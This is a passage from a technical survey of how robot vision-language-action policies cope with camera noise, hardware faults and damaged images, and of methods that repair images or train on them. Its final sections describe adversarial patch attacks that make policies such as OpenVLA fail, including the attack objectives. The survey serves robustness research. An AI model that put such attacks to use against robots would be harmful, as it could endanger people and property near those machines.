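On the final set of variants, the noise scores change only slightly, to 75.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 15.2% for OpenVLA. Under noise, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.3% of Spatial tasks but 63.5% of Long ones, and π0-fast drops from 93.2% on Spatial to 46.1% on Long. UniVLA does better on Long (25.4%) than on Spatial (15.7%). As with RobustNav's longer routes, this comparison can't isolate the effect of longer exposure to noise.

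All ten policies lost more to viewpoint changes than to noise, and for π0 the loss was five times as large. A likely reason is that blur leaves every object in the same part of the image, while moving the camera changes where each place on the table appears in the image. Fei and colleagues also found that several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target had moved. This suggests that the policies had partly learned where objects usually are, and blur does not affect that knowledge. However, blur and camera movement have no common scale, and moving a camera 75° around the table may be a greater disturbance than any of the blurs.

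The noise score is also an average over five operations that can affect policies differently. Lee and colleagues reported results for each operation separately for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7, though they corrupted the images from both cameras and began partway through the task. Fog at severity 5 reduced SmolVLA's success from 71.5% to 46.0% but GR00T's only from 81.5% to 78.0%. Glass blur lowered GR00T's success more, to 40.0%, compared with 56.5% for SmolVLA. A combined score could rank either policy higher, depending on how many variants used each operation.

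Evidence from real robots is limited. In the supplement to the conference version, Fei and colleagues report that an arm picked up cookies in 66.7% of trials without perturbation, and in 60%, 40% and 0% at three increasing noise levels. The percentages suggest five trials per noise level, and zero successes in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

Newer policies do better in simulation. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 solved 80.0% of the 10,030 variants without training on them, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. That is still almost 17 points below ABot-M0's clean success rate of 96.75%. On clean LIBERO, by contrast, the six current models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) are within 1.6 points of one another.

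Researchers normally run each variant once. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) justifies this by noting that each original task has about 250 variants, and calculates a standard error below one percentage point for a whole suite. That calculation treats episodes as independent. *RoboSeed* notes that a single run also can't show whether a policy would solve the same variant again.

### Black frames and the wrist camera

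Several policies' success rates fell only slightly when Fei and colleagues changed the lighting. To find out why, they replaced camera images with black frames for the whole episode. With all cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. With only the scene camera black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera provides close-range information about shape and contact, and is less sensitive to lighting changes than the scene camera.

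The near-zero result with every camera black doesn't prove that these policies do more than replay memorised motions, because a black image is itself unfamiliar and could disrupt a policy that would otherwise have managed by habit. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that succeeds without an input did not need it, but one that fails may have needed the input or may have reacted badly to the replacement. The 43–67% success rates are therefore firmer evidence than the near-zero ones.

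Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on Cosmos Policy, a WAM, using the viewpoint variants of LIBERO-Plus and 1,200 episodes per condition:

| Images | Success |
|---|---|
| Both cameras | 80.5% |
| Scene camera replaced with noise | 69.7% |
| Scene camera black | 66.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 0.2% |

Cosmos Policy solves two-thirds of the viewpoint variants without any scene image, although these variants are meant to measure how well a policy copes when the scene camera moves. In a version that Huang and colleagues trained without the wrist camera, viewpoint changes lower the score by 67 points instead of 19. Because wrist images can make up for a changed scene view, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) omits them from its simulated tests.

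The noise score has the same weakness. A policy with two cameras may score well because it interprets blurred images well or because it relies on the wrist camera. In a real workshop, smoke would affect both cameras, and a greasy fingerprint could just as easily be on the wrist lens. Later experiments black out one camera at a time and record collisions and dropped objects.

### Two changes at once

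Fei and colleagues also combined pairs of changes, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times per condition. They summarise each pair with a "compositionality gap". Let s(a, b) be the success rate, where a is 1 if the first change is present and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for the other change. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives

p(a, b) = s(a, b) / [s(0,0) + s(0,1) + s(1,0) + s(1,1)].

If every condition has the same number of trials, p(a, b) is the share of all successes that occurred in that condition. The gap is then

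Δ = p(1,1) − [p(1,0) + p(1,1)] × [p(0,1) + p(1,1)].

This is the covariance between the two changes among successful episodes. It is negative when fewer of these episodes have both changes than would if the changes occurred independently among them.

OpenVLA-OFT's standard clean success rate is 97.1%. It succeeded in 57.3% of episodes with a changed viewpoint, 71.5% with noise and 36.7% with both.

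- Share of successes with both changes: 36.7 / 262.6 = 0.1398
- Share with a changed viewpoint: (57.3 + 36.7) / 262.6 = 0.3580
- Share with noise: (71.5 + 36.7) / 262.6 = 0.4120
- Gap: 0.1398 − 0.3580 × 0.4120 = −0.0077

The number is easier to interpret as a success rate. The policy keeps 59% of its clean success rate under the viewpoint change alone and 74% under noise alone. If these fractions multiplied, it would succeed in 42.2% of episodes with both changes. It actually succeeds in 36.7%, about five and a half points lower.

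Fei and colleagues found negative gaps for all 15 pairs, and 12 were statistically significant at the 5% level, including every pair that involved noise. They conclude that tests of single changes can't predict performance under combined ones.

However, the gap is conditioned on success, so it doesn't measure how often the policy succeeds overall. A policy with success rates of 80%, 40%, 40% and 20% has a gap of zero, and so does one with 8%, 4%, 4% and 2%. The gap's sign also depends on assuming that separate losses multiply. If they added instead, the losses from the viewpoint change (39.8 points) and noise (25.6 points) would leave a success rate of 31.7%, which is lower than the actual 36.7%. RobustNav's combination of a cracked lens and motion blur was a clearer case of interaction, because performance was worse than either multiplying or adding the losses would predict.

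### LIBERO-RIG: lasting hardware faults

A year after LIBERO-Plus, *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested faults in the robot's own hardware and setup, including the wrist camera. It varied eleven properties, such as camera mounting, lens angle, calibration, control rate and gripper pad wear. Each property has five severity levels, fixed in advance by physical size instead of by which policies succeed. Nine models were run for 500 episodes per condition, 881,500 in total. As in LIBERO-Plus, each fault lasts the whole episode.

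Across the eight models tested on all four suites, average success fell from 93.2% without faults to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe. The following results are averages over all five levels. OFT-Plus is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained further on LIBERO-Plus changes.

| Fault | Range | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
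|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Scene camera turned in place | 2–25° | 86.7% | 80.1% | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Scene camera moved | 5–50° | 74.2% | 77.4% | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Different lens on scene camera | ±2–18° field of view | 92.9% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 1–15°, 2–30 mm | 67.4% | 88.4% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Noise in reported hand position and angle | 2–50 mm, 0.5–8° | 96.8% | 97.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |

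The wrist-camera row covers a perturbation missing from LIBERO-Plus, whose results alone would overstate the robustness of π0.5 and OFT-Plus. π0.5 has the best overall average in LIBERO-RIG, but a displaced wrist camera hurts it more than any of the other ten faults. OFT-Plus improves on OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera changes, but not when the wrist camera does.

Noise in proprioception had almost no effect, even when the reported hand position was off by centimetres. When Cui and colleagues completely corrupted the position reported to OpenVLA-OFT, its success on LIBERO-Spatial stayed at 97.0%. The policy apparently locates the arm mainly from camera images. This fits the collapse under all-black images and suggests that proprioception would be a weak substitute for a failed camera.

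Cui and colleagues also varied how often the controller runs. At 5 steps a second instead of 20, average success fell to 15.3%. An action chunk takes four times as long at that rate, and each command also moves the arm further than the policy expects. Restoring the usual time between images brought OpenVLA-OFT back to 80% of its normal success rate, while giving it four times as long to finish the task brought it to only 21%.

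To keep the comparison fair, they replayed human demonstrations with the altered scene cameras and checked whether the objects the robot needed were visible. In about 5% of camera-fault episodes, at least one of these objects never appeared. Most of the large drops in success had another cause. With the scene camera moved by 35°, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 23% even though the objects were always in view.

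*CoTinyVLA*'s standard error assumes that episodes are independent, and LIBERO-RIG also shows how much that assumption can matter. At the middle severity level, treating all 168,000 episodes as independent gives a range of 76.5% to 76.9% for average success. Accounting for the similarity of episodes from the same task widens the range to 74.2% to 78.9%. The correction for LIBERO-Plus would be smaller because it has far fewer episodes per task, but its published margins are still likely to be too narrow.

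### What a single noise score leaves out

OpenVLA-OFT fails in 23% of episodes when noise is present from reset. The score does not separate episodes in which the policy never found the object from those in which it dropped the object on the way. It also doesn't measure what would have happened if the noise had begun with the bowl already in the gripper, or had cleared after two seconds. A policy that needs a sharp image only for the final approach to an object might succeed despite a long period of noise at the start, but fail because of a short one during that approach.

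A test's conclusions can depend on when the corruption begins. Lee and colleagues' method, SALT, adjusts a small part of the policy during the episode, using the unexecuted end of the previous action chunk as a guide to the actions the policy had planned before the image deteriorated. When the corruption began mid-task, SALT raised SmolVLA's average success rate from 43.9% to 53.2%. When the corruption was present from the first query, SALT made almost no difference because it had no plan from a clean image to use as a guide. LIBERO-Plus applies noise from reset, so a test of that kind would have missed the improvement.

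## Training on noise and repairing images: RobustVLA and CRT

Developers can make a policy more robust to lasting noise by training it on perturbed images, or by repairing each image before an unchanged policy receives it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, trained two VLAs on perturbed inputs. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, built a repair module, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT). In one test, CRT raised success from 2% to 87%. However, both groups measured most of their gains on corruptions they had also used in training.

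### RobustVLA's 17 perturbations

Guo and colleagues presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, under the title *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*. They began by testing existing policies on LIBERO with 17 perturbations, one at a time:

- **Images (six):** Gaussian noise in every pixel (standard deviation 70 on the 0–255 brightness scale), dead pixels (10% of pixels forced to black or white), blur, random colour changes, rotation by up to 20°, and shifts by up to 15% of the image.
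- **Actions (five):** two kinds of random noise, a constant bias, random flips to an extreme value, and sudden spikes.
- **Environment (three):** extra objects, changing light, and a 200-newton push on the arm that lasts about five steps and recurs every 40 to 50 steps.
- **Instructions (three):** different words, different sentence structure, and distracting or ambiguous text.

Action perturbations did the most harm on average, cutting π0's success rate from 96.0% to 44.5%. Dead pixels were the most harmful single perturbation, reducing the success rate to 20.8%, followed by the constant action bias at 23.0%. That bias was only 0.03 but did more damage than random action noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Random errors probably partly cancel out, while a constant one pushes the arm the same way at every step.

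Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. They compared noise levels as percentages of each input's or output's maximum value, and action noise of 5% made π0 fail completely. But the same percentage can be a larger disturbance to actions than to images. A 5% change in brightness is hard to see, whereas a 5% error in every movement can quickly take a gripper off course.

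The blur barely affected π0 (93.7%), but it was very mild. Guo and colleagues call it motion blur, although their formula describes a Gaussian blur with a spread of one pixel, the same as the weakest Gaussian blur in LIBERO-Plus.

### The training objective

π0 produces an action chunk by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step towards a plausible chunk, a technique called flow matching. During training, the network receives an observation o and a point on the straight line between some random numbers and a demonstrated chunk. It predicts the direction of that line. If v(o) is the prediction and u is the true direction, the ordinary loss is

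L_clean = ‖v(o) − u‖².

RobustVLA adds a term for perturbed inputs. Let ω be one of the perturbations, such as dead pixels or a reworded instruction. The new term is

L_in = ‖v(ω(o)) − u‖².

The target u stays the same because the perturbation doesn't change what the robot should do. The network therefore learns to produce the same actions from clean and perturbed inputs. Guo and colleagues also add a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel, which they optimise in three steps to increase the loss.

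Another term, L_out, prepares the policy for errors in its actions. The training procedure adds a change δ of at most 0.03 to each number in the demonstrated actions, again choosing δ in three steps to make the loss as large as possible. The network then trains on these altered actions as well as the originals. Guo and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, which discourages a network from becoming overconfident about one exact answer. The full loss gives the three terms equal weight:

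L = L_clean + L_in + L_out.

The procedure must also choose which input perturbation to use at each training step. Always choosing the most harmful one would neglect the rest, while choosing at random would waste time on easy ones. RobustVLA uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which selects the perturbation with the highest score

r_i + α√(ln n / n_i).

Here r_i is the normalised increase in loss that perturbation i causes compared with a clean input, n is the number of training steps so far, n_i is the number of times the procedure has recently used perturbation i, and α is 1. The second part of the score is a bonus for perturbations that the procedure has seldom tried. At step 1,000, a perturbation used 10 times gets a bonus of 0.83, and one used 40 times gets 0.42.

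### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table gives success rates for π0 and three versions with additional training. "Random choice" trains on randomly selected input perturbations without RobustVLA's other additions. "No UCB" is RobustVLA without its selection rule.

| Perturbation | π0 | Random choice | No UCB | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
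| Gaussian pixel noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 84.3% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Blur | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Rotation | 73.3% | 85.9% | 70.7% | 94.4% |
| Shift | 74.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% | 92.7% |
| Average, images | 62.6% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 90.0% |
| Average, actions | 44.5% | 44.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Average, environment | 74.8% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 76.9% |
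| Average, instructions | 80.9% | 69.3% | 78.4% | 88.5% |
| Average, all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 76.6% |

How RobustVLA chooses its training perturbations matters. RobustVLA gains 27 points on perturbed images and loses half a point on clean ones. Training on randomly chosen perturbations improves the image average by only seven points and makes the policy worse at following altered instructions, so over all 17 perturbations it does slightly worse than no extra training.

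Most of the robustness to image changes comes from training on perturbed inputs (L_in). Without L_out, the average success rate under image perturbations is still 87.0%. Without L_in, it is 62.0%, about the same as for the original π0, although success with dead pixels is 40.8%, double that of the original.

The benefit also depends on the original policy. For OpenVLA, the same training raised success under Gaussian noise from 0.8% to 60.9% and under dead pixels from 21.6% to 68.9%. But its success with rotated images rose only four points, to 26.6%, while π0 gained 21 points.

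For the real-robot tests, Guo and colleagues trained policies on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as placing bread on a plate. They ran 160 trials per method, ten for each task under each of the four types of perturbation. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative.

More demonstrations narrowed the gap between π0 and RobustVLA. When picking up a blue bowl, π0 succeeded in 15 of 40 trials after 25 demonstrations, compared with 37 for RobustVLA. After 100 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 26 and RobustVLA in 38. Both differences between the policies are too large to be chance. However, only ten of each 40 trials involved image noise, and Guo and colleagues added that noise in software, so the trials don't show how either policy would cope with a faulty camera.

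### A different method with the same name

In November 2025, *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an unrelated method with the same name, so "RobustVLA" in a table may refer to either. This one uses reinforcement learning to continue training OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, with penalties for actions that change sharply in response to small changes in the input and for abrupt changes to the policy between updates. The five tests shift images from both cameras by up to 30%, rotate them by up to 30°, change their colours, cover parts with blocks, or replace parts with random noise. The method averaged 82.5% success, against 80.6% for OpenVLA-OFT and 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, the reinforcement-learning method on which it builds. Each policy was tested on 10,000 episodes (50 starting states for each of 40 tasks, in each of the five tests), so a gap of nearly two points is probably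 not just sampling error if the episodes are independent. The gap is still small, and the training also included observation noise.

### How CRT repairs an image

CRT sits between the camera and a frozen policy, one whose parameters don't change. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and combines information across patches. CRT then assembles the vectors into a repaired image of the original size.

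Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues adapted the design from a network for much smaller images. Each patch vector also includes pixels from slightly shifted copies of the image, to preserve fine detail. Rotary position embeddings encode the patches' relative positions, and a modified form of attention helps the network focus on local texture.

The training data consist of pairs of clean and corrupted frames. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell repaired images from genuine clean ones, and CRT learns to make this difficult. Its loss is

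L = 10 L₁ + (1 − SSIM) + 0.05 L_adv.

L₁ measures the absolute difference between repaired and clean pixels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the images' brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. Minimising pixel differences alone tends to produce blurry images, so L_adv, the loss from the discriminator, encourages sharp edges. L_adv has a small weight because a realistic image doesn't help the robot if it shows the cup in the wrong place.

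The tests use LIBERO-Long and Meta-World, a simulated benchmark with 50 manipulation tasks. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues trained a separate CRT for each benchmark on frames from one successful run of every task, which gave 27,310 pairs for LIBERO-Long and 21,350 for Meta-World. The five corruptions are a black square in the centre, Gaussian noise, black horizontal lines over 20% of the image, the same lines over 50%, and blurred patches that imitate water drops. The table gives success rates without and with CRT.

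| Corruption | π0.5, LIBERO-Long | SmolVLA, LIBERO-Long | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% → 89% | 43% → 33% | 58% → 47% |
| Black square | 65% → 89% | 16% → 11% | 33% → 40.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% → 79% | 13% → 4% | 27.6% → 34.6% |
| Lines over 20% | 62% → 89% | 1% → 15% | 20% → 41.4% |
| Lines over 50% | 2% → 87% | 0% → 3% | 20.6% → 32.2% |
| Water drops | 68% → 87% | 11% → 15% | 40% → 43.3% |

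For π0.5, CRT almost completely reverses the effect of every corruption except Gaussian noise. Under Gaussian noise, success fell from 87% to 79% with CRT, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this case among the recoveries. The LIBERO-Long rates are all whole percentages, which would fit 100 episodes per condition. With that few episodes, an eight-point drop could be chance, though SmolVLA also did worse with CRT under Gaussian noise on LIBERO-Long.

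SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, benefits less from CRT. On LIBERO-Long, CRT lowers its success under two of the five corruptions and barely helps with the heavier lines. On Meta-World, CRT raises success under all five, but never back to the original 58%.

### Corruptions absent from training

CRT's training and test images come from the same tasks, and the same software adds the same types of damage to both, although the positions of the lines and drops vary. The results therefore show that CRT can remove familiar damage from images of familiar scenes. The tests don't cover new types of damage, such as a cracked lens, or new scenes, such as an unfamiliar kitchen.

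RobustVLA has a similar limitation, because its training rule selects perturbations from the same set used in the tests. Guo and colleagues say the method also generalises to perturbations absent from training, such as an external push. RobustVLA raised success under that push from 37.1% to 40.8%, but a push isn't an image corruption. A test with varying noise strengths gives better evidence of generalisation. The gain on perturbed images grew from about two points at 3.9% noise to 75 points at 35% noise, well above the 27% noise used in the main Gaussian test.

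Results from other training methods suggest that robustness to one corruption carries over only partly to others. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) trains first on perturbed inputs and then on clean ones, and reports limited robustness to unfamiliar image changes. *StableVLA* (2026), which changes the policy's architecture, uses a stricter test. It applies ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 3 to 5, none of which occur in training, so familiarity with them can't explain any improvement.

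The strongest evidence for repair on a real robot comes from Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*. Their module, ACO-MoE, contains several repair networks and selects one for each frame. They placed it before π0.5 on an arm with a scene camera and a wrist camera, and ran 20 trials per condition on each of two tasks:

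| Condition | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Motion blur added in software | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dimmed room with added noise | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

The module had trained on the same kind of blur. But its only training on darkness used artificially darkened images, and it still worked when Fang and colleagues dimmed the room. This is evidence that training on simulated damage can help a module repair images affected by a related physical problem.

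Fang and colleagues also tested the module in simulation on six families of corruption it had not trained on. The tasks were simpler control problems, such as balancing a pole or making a figure walk. With repair, the controller kept between 70% and 97% of its average score on clean images, so some unfamiliar corruptions probably remained difficult.

Adapting the policy during the episode avoids the need to predict the corruption. SALT, from Lee and colleagues, does this using leftover actions as a guide. It raised GR00T N1.7's average success from 58.7% to 66.0% under five LIBERO-Plus corruptions. On a real arm, it raised average task progress from 0.51 to 0.62 (where 1 is complete) when someone switched off the lights or covered a camera. These gains are smaller than CRT's best for π0.5, but SALT needs no training on specific corruptions.

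### The cost on clean images

A robot's cameras work most of the time, so even a small loss on clean images matters. With CRT, π0.5 loses one point on clean images, but SmolVLA loses 10 on LIBERO-Long and 11 on Meta-World. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller policies are more sensitive to the slight changes that repair introduces. The training data may also contribute. CRT's training pairs all have a corrupted input, while a tenth of ACO-MoE's inputs were clean, which teaches it to leave good images alone. On clean frames, ACO-MoE changed the predicted joint angles by only 0.015°. But Fang and colleagues tested it with π0.5, which also lost little with CRT.

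Repair also takes time. CRT needs 10 to 50 milliseconds and ACO-MoE 1.3 milliseconds for both images, neither of which is long compared with π0.5's own computation. BYOVLA, an older and much slower approach, uses other large models to paint over irrelevant parts of the image that affect the policy. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it took about 50 times as long as RobustVLA and improved π0's average on perturbed images by only four points.

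Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues propose switching CRT on only when a detector finds a corruption. This would leave clean images unaltered, but a visible corruption isn't always harmful. π0.5 succeeded in 87% of episodes under Gaussian noise without any repair, and a detector that responded to the noise would have switched on a module that apparently made performance worse. Fang and colleagues similarly found that rain, snow, haze, noise and heavy compression changed π0.5's prediction error by at most 8%, even at full strength, while strong blur and darkness more than doubled it.

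Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, address this problem directly. For each corruption in an image, their model estimates

Δ = (risk of failure with the corruption) − (risk of failure without it).

A robot could then repair only the corruptions with a high Δ. The model learns from episodes with known corruptions and estimates Δ from the current image and instruction. On LIBERO-Object, with several corruptions at once, its average error for OpenVLA was about 10 percentage points, compared with 24 to 31 for general vision-language models. In one real trial, it gave a distracting object a low score and darkness a high one, and the robot succeeded after someone corrected the lighting. However, the model covers only a fixed list of corruption types. Δ is also the benefit of removing a corruption completely, so an imperfect repair may help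 less.

### Repair cannot recover a blank frame

A repair module that processes one image at a time can use only that image and what it learned in training. If the camera goes black, the input is the same whether the cup is to the left or the right of the plate, so the repaired image must be the same too. Under CRT's L₁ loss, the best value for each pixel would be its median in the training images. The result would resemble a typical scene, and the policy might reach for the cup's usual position even if the cup was elsewhere.

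The corruptions that CRT repairs best leave much more of the scene visible. Even when black lines cover half the image, parts of most objects can be seen between them. π0.5's rise from 2% to 87% therefore suggests that the necessary information was still in the image but the policy couldn't use it. RobustVLA's result with dead pixels can be explained similarly, since nine-tenths of the pixels were intact.

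The black square is a harder case because it completely hides the centre of the image. CRT still raised π0.5's success from 65% to 89%. It probably filled the gap partly with what its training images usually contained there, which works in LIBERO because objects start in similar places each time. Moving the target to an unusual position behind the square would test this explanation. The simpler repair module that Zhang and colleagues tested in LIBERO-MAX doesn't repair such large gaps, because it ignores any estimated gap that covers more than 30% of an image.

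A frozen frame can be sharp, so a module that repairs frames one at a time has nothing to fix. When the feed is black or frozen, the policy has to get information about the current scene from another input. Training with black frames is one way to teach it to rely on that input.

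## Images optimised to make a robot fail: adversarial patches

An adversarial perturbation is an image change optimised to do the most harm to a particular policy, whereas blur, fog and dead pixels degrade an image in the same way whichever policy receives it. In one set of tests on OpenVLA, a random square covering 5% of the image reduced the success rate from about 75% to 53%, while an optimised square of the same size reduced it to zero.

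### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let π be the policy, o a camera image, a the correct action, and T_δ the transformation that applies a perturbation δ to the image. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise the average of L(π(T_δ(o)), a), subject to δ ∈ B.

The loss L measures how wrong the predicted action is, for example by its squared distance from a. The set B contains the changes the attacker may make. Without this limit, the attacker could trivially succeed by replacing the whole image. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong action counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong action and brings the policy's output as close to it as possible. A perturbation is universal if the same δ works on many images or tasks.

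One common choice of B limits how much each pixel value can change. It requires ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale can become anything from 112 to 128. People rarely notice such a change, but it can affect all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

These small changes are powerful because they can all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a policy's output were a weighted sum of n pixel values, with every weight equal to w or −w. An attacker who raises the pixels with positive weights by ε and lowers the others by ε shifts the output by n × ε × |w|. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √n × ε × |w|. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the attacker's shift is about 388 times the typical random one. Real networks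 aren't linear, so this ratio is only an illustration, but it helps explain why a policy can tolerate random noise but fail under an adversarial change of the same size.

For a patch attack, B allows any colours but only inside a small area. The patch is easy to see, but an attacker can print it and leave it on the table, whereas changing every pixel requires access to the camera's data.

### What the attacker knows and controls

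*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines white-box access as full knowledge of the policy, including its weights and gradients. The gradients show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the policy's outputs. They can query the policy repeatedly and keep the changes that work, or optimise the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target policy. White-box tests estimate the worst case. They are also realistic for a robot that runs a publicly released policy such as OpenVLA, since anyone can download the weights.

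Attacks also differ in whether the patch is digital or printed. A digital patch overwrites pixels after the camera captures the image, while a printed patch has to work at different distances, angles and light levels, and the arm may cover it. Results with a digital patch therefore give little idea of how well the same pattern would work when printed.

### From video games to robot arms

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that play four Atari games from screen images. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale cut the score by half or more. This is about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale, so an ordinary camera feed, which rounds brightness to whole levels, couldn't carry the perturbation. When the attack was instead allowed to make large changes to a few pixels, it drew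 a false ball below the real one in Pong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether perturbations optimised on one policy harm others. The perturbations did the most harm to the original policy, less to a policy trained separately with the same algorithm, and least to one trained with a different algorithm, though even there they lowered scores considerably in most games.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalised the problem in general terms. For each true state s, the adversary may show the agent any observation from a set B(s), and the strongest adversary minimises the agent's total reward over the episode. This is a stricter test than maximising the error at each step, because the harm an error causes depends on when it occurs as well as on its size. The paper also proves that the loss of reward is at most a constant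 times the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed observation can cause. Its defence therefore penalises such changes during training. In Pong, an attack with a bound of 1/255 reduced an ordinary policy's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. A policy trained with the penalty still scored 21 under attack.

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) extended these attacks to robot manipulation. It targets diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into actions step by step, much as π0 does. The attack, DP-Attacker, has white-box access and changes pixel values by at most 0.03, or just under eight brightness levels. On a simulated task of moving a can between bins, one policy succeeded in 92% of 50 episodes with clean images and 88% with random noise. Adding one fixed adversarial change to every frame reduced success to 8%, and using a new change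 for every query reduced it to zero.

Computing a new change took between one and two seconds. A simulator can pause during this time, but a real robot that needs a new action several times a second can't. The fixed change is the more practical threat because the attacker can prepare it in advance.

### Errors in the predicted action: Wang and colleagues

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest attempts to attack a VLA with patches. It was presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. The attack targeted OpenVLA, which uses only the scene camera and chooses each of the seven numbers in an action from 256 evenly spaced values. An ordinary attack on a classifier tries to make it choose any wrong option. Against OpenVLA, such an attack could succeed by shifting a number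 to a neighbouring value, but that changes the number by only about 0.007, which hardly affects the arm's movement.

Their three objectives therefore take account of the size or direction of the error:

- The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes chosen numbers towards the end of their range that is furthest from the correct value. If the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, it aims for −1.
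- The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) treats the hand's three movement numbers as a direction in space. If a is the correct movement and a′ the predicted one, it minimises α cos(a′, a) + β/‖a′ − a‖, where α and β are weights. The cosine is lowest when the hand moves in the opposite direction, and the fraction is small when the error is large.
- The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) aims for a value that the attacker chooses. In the tests this was zero, which for a movement number means no motion along that axis.

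Wang and colleagues measured how often episodes failed and how far the actions strayed from the correct ones. For the latter, they defined the normalised action discrepancy, which is the error in a predicted action value divided by the largest error possible within its range. If the range is −1 to 1, the correct value is 0.2 and the policy predicts −0.4, the error is 0.6 out of a possible 1.2, or 50%.

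They optimised some patches on simulated images, using a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, and others on recordings of a real arm, using the original OpenVLA. They call the second setting "physical", but they pasted both kinds of patch digitally into LIBERO images, in places where the patch would not hide the robot or any object. The "physical" setting therefore tests whether a patch transfers from real recordings to simulation, not whether it works when printed. The table gives average success rates over the four suites, converted from their failure rates, with 500 episodes per suite. The UADA and TMA rows are for attacks on all three movement numbers.

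| Image | Patch made from simulated images | Patch made from real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Random patch | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| UPA | 10.3% | 29.3% |
| TMA | 0% | 13.4% |
| UADA | 0% | 0% |

A generic attack that only tries to make OpenVLA choose wrong values, using patches made from simulated images, also cut the success rate to 0.5%, so success rates cannot show whether UADA is an improvement. UADA did cause larger action errors, with a discrepancy of 21.0% for the first movement number, compared with 14.1% for the generic attack. Either error was enough to make nearly every episode fail, perhaps because a patch that stays in view causes similar errors at query after query, like the small constant bias that greatly harmed π0 in Guo and colleagues' tests.

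TMA's effect depended on which number in the robot's action it targeted. With patches made from real recordings, OpenVLA still succeeded in 49% of episodes when TMA targeted the third movement number, but in only 11% when it targeted the gripper.

In 100 trials with a UADA patch, a real robot arm failed just over 43% of the time. The main results don't include a failure rate for that arm with a random patch, so it is unclear how many of the failures the optimised pattern caused.

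Some of the optimised patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA became oversensitive to these shapes because its training data included few kinds of robot and camera position. This would fit the finding by Cui and colleagues that OpenVLA-OFT locates its arm mainly from images, since a patch that resembles part of an arm could plausibly mislead a policy that does this.

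### Errors inside the image encoder: EDPA

UADA and UPA need gradients from the whole policy, as well as knowledge of how it represents actions or how the arm moves. The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), introduced in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), needs only the parameters of the image and instruction encoders.

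EDPA has two aims. It makes the image vectors differ as much as possible from those of the clean image, and it changes how closely they match the words of the instruction. Let p_i be an image vector, p′_i the same vector when the patch is present, and w_j the vector for a word or part of a word. The change in matching is the average over all i and j of

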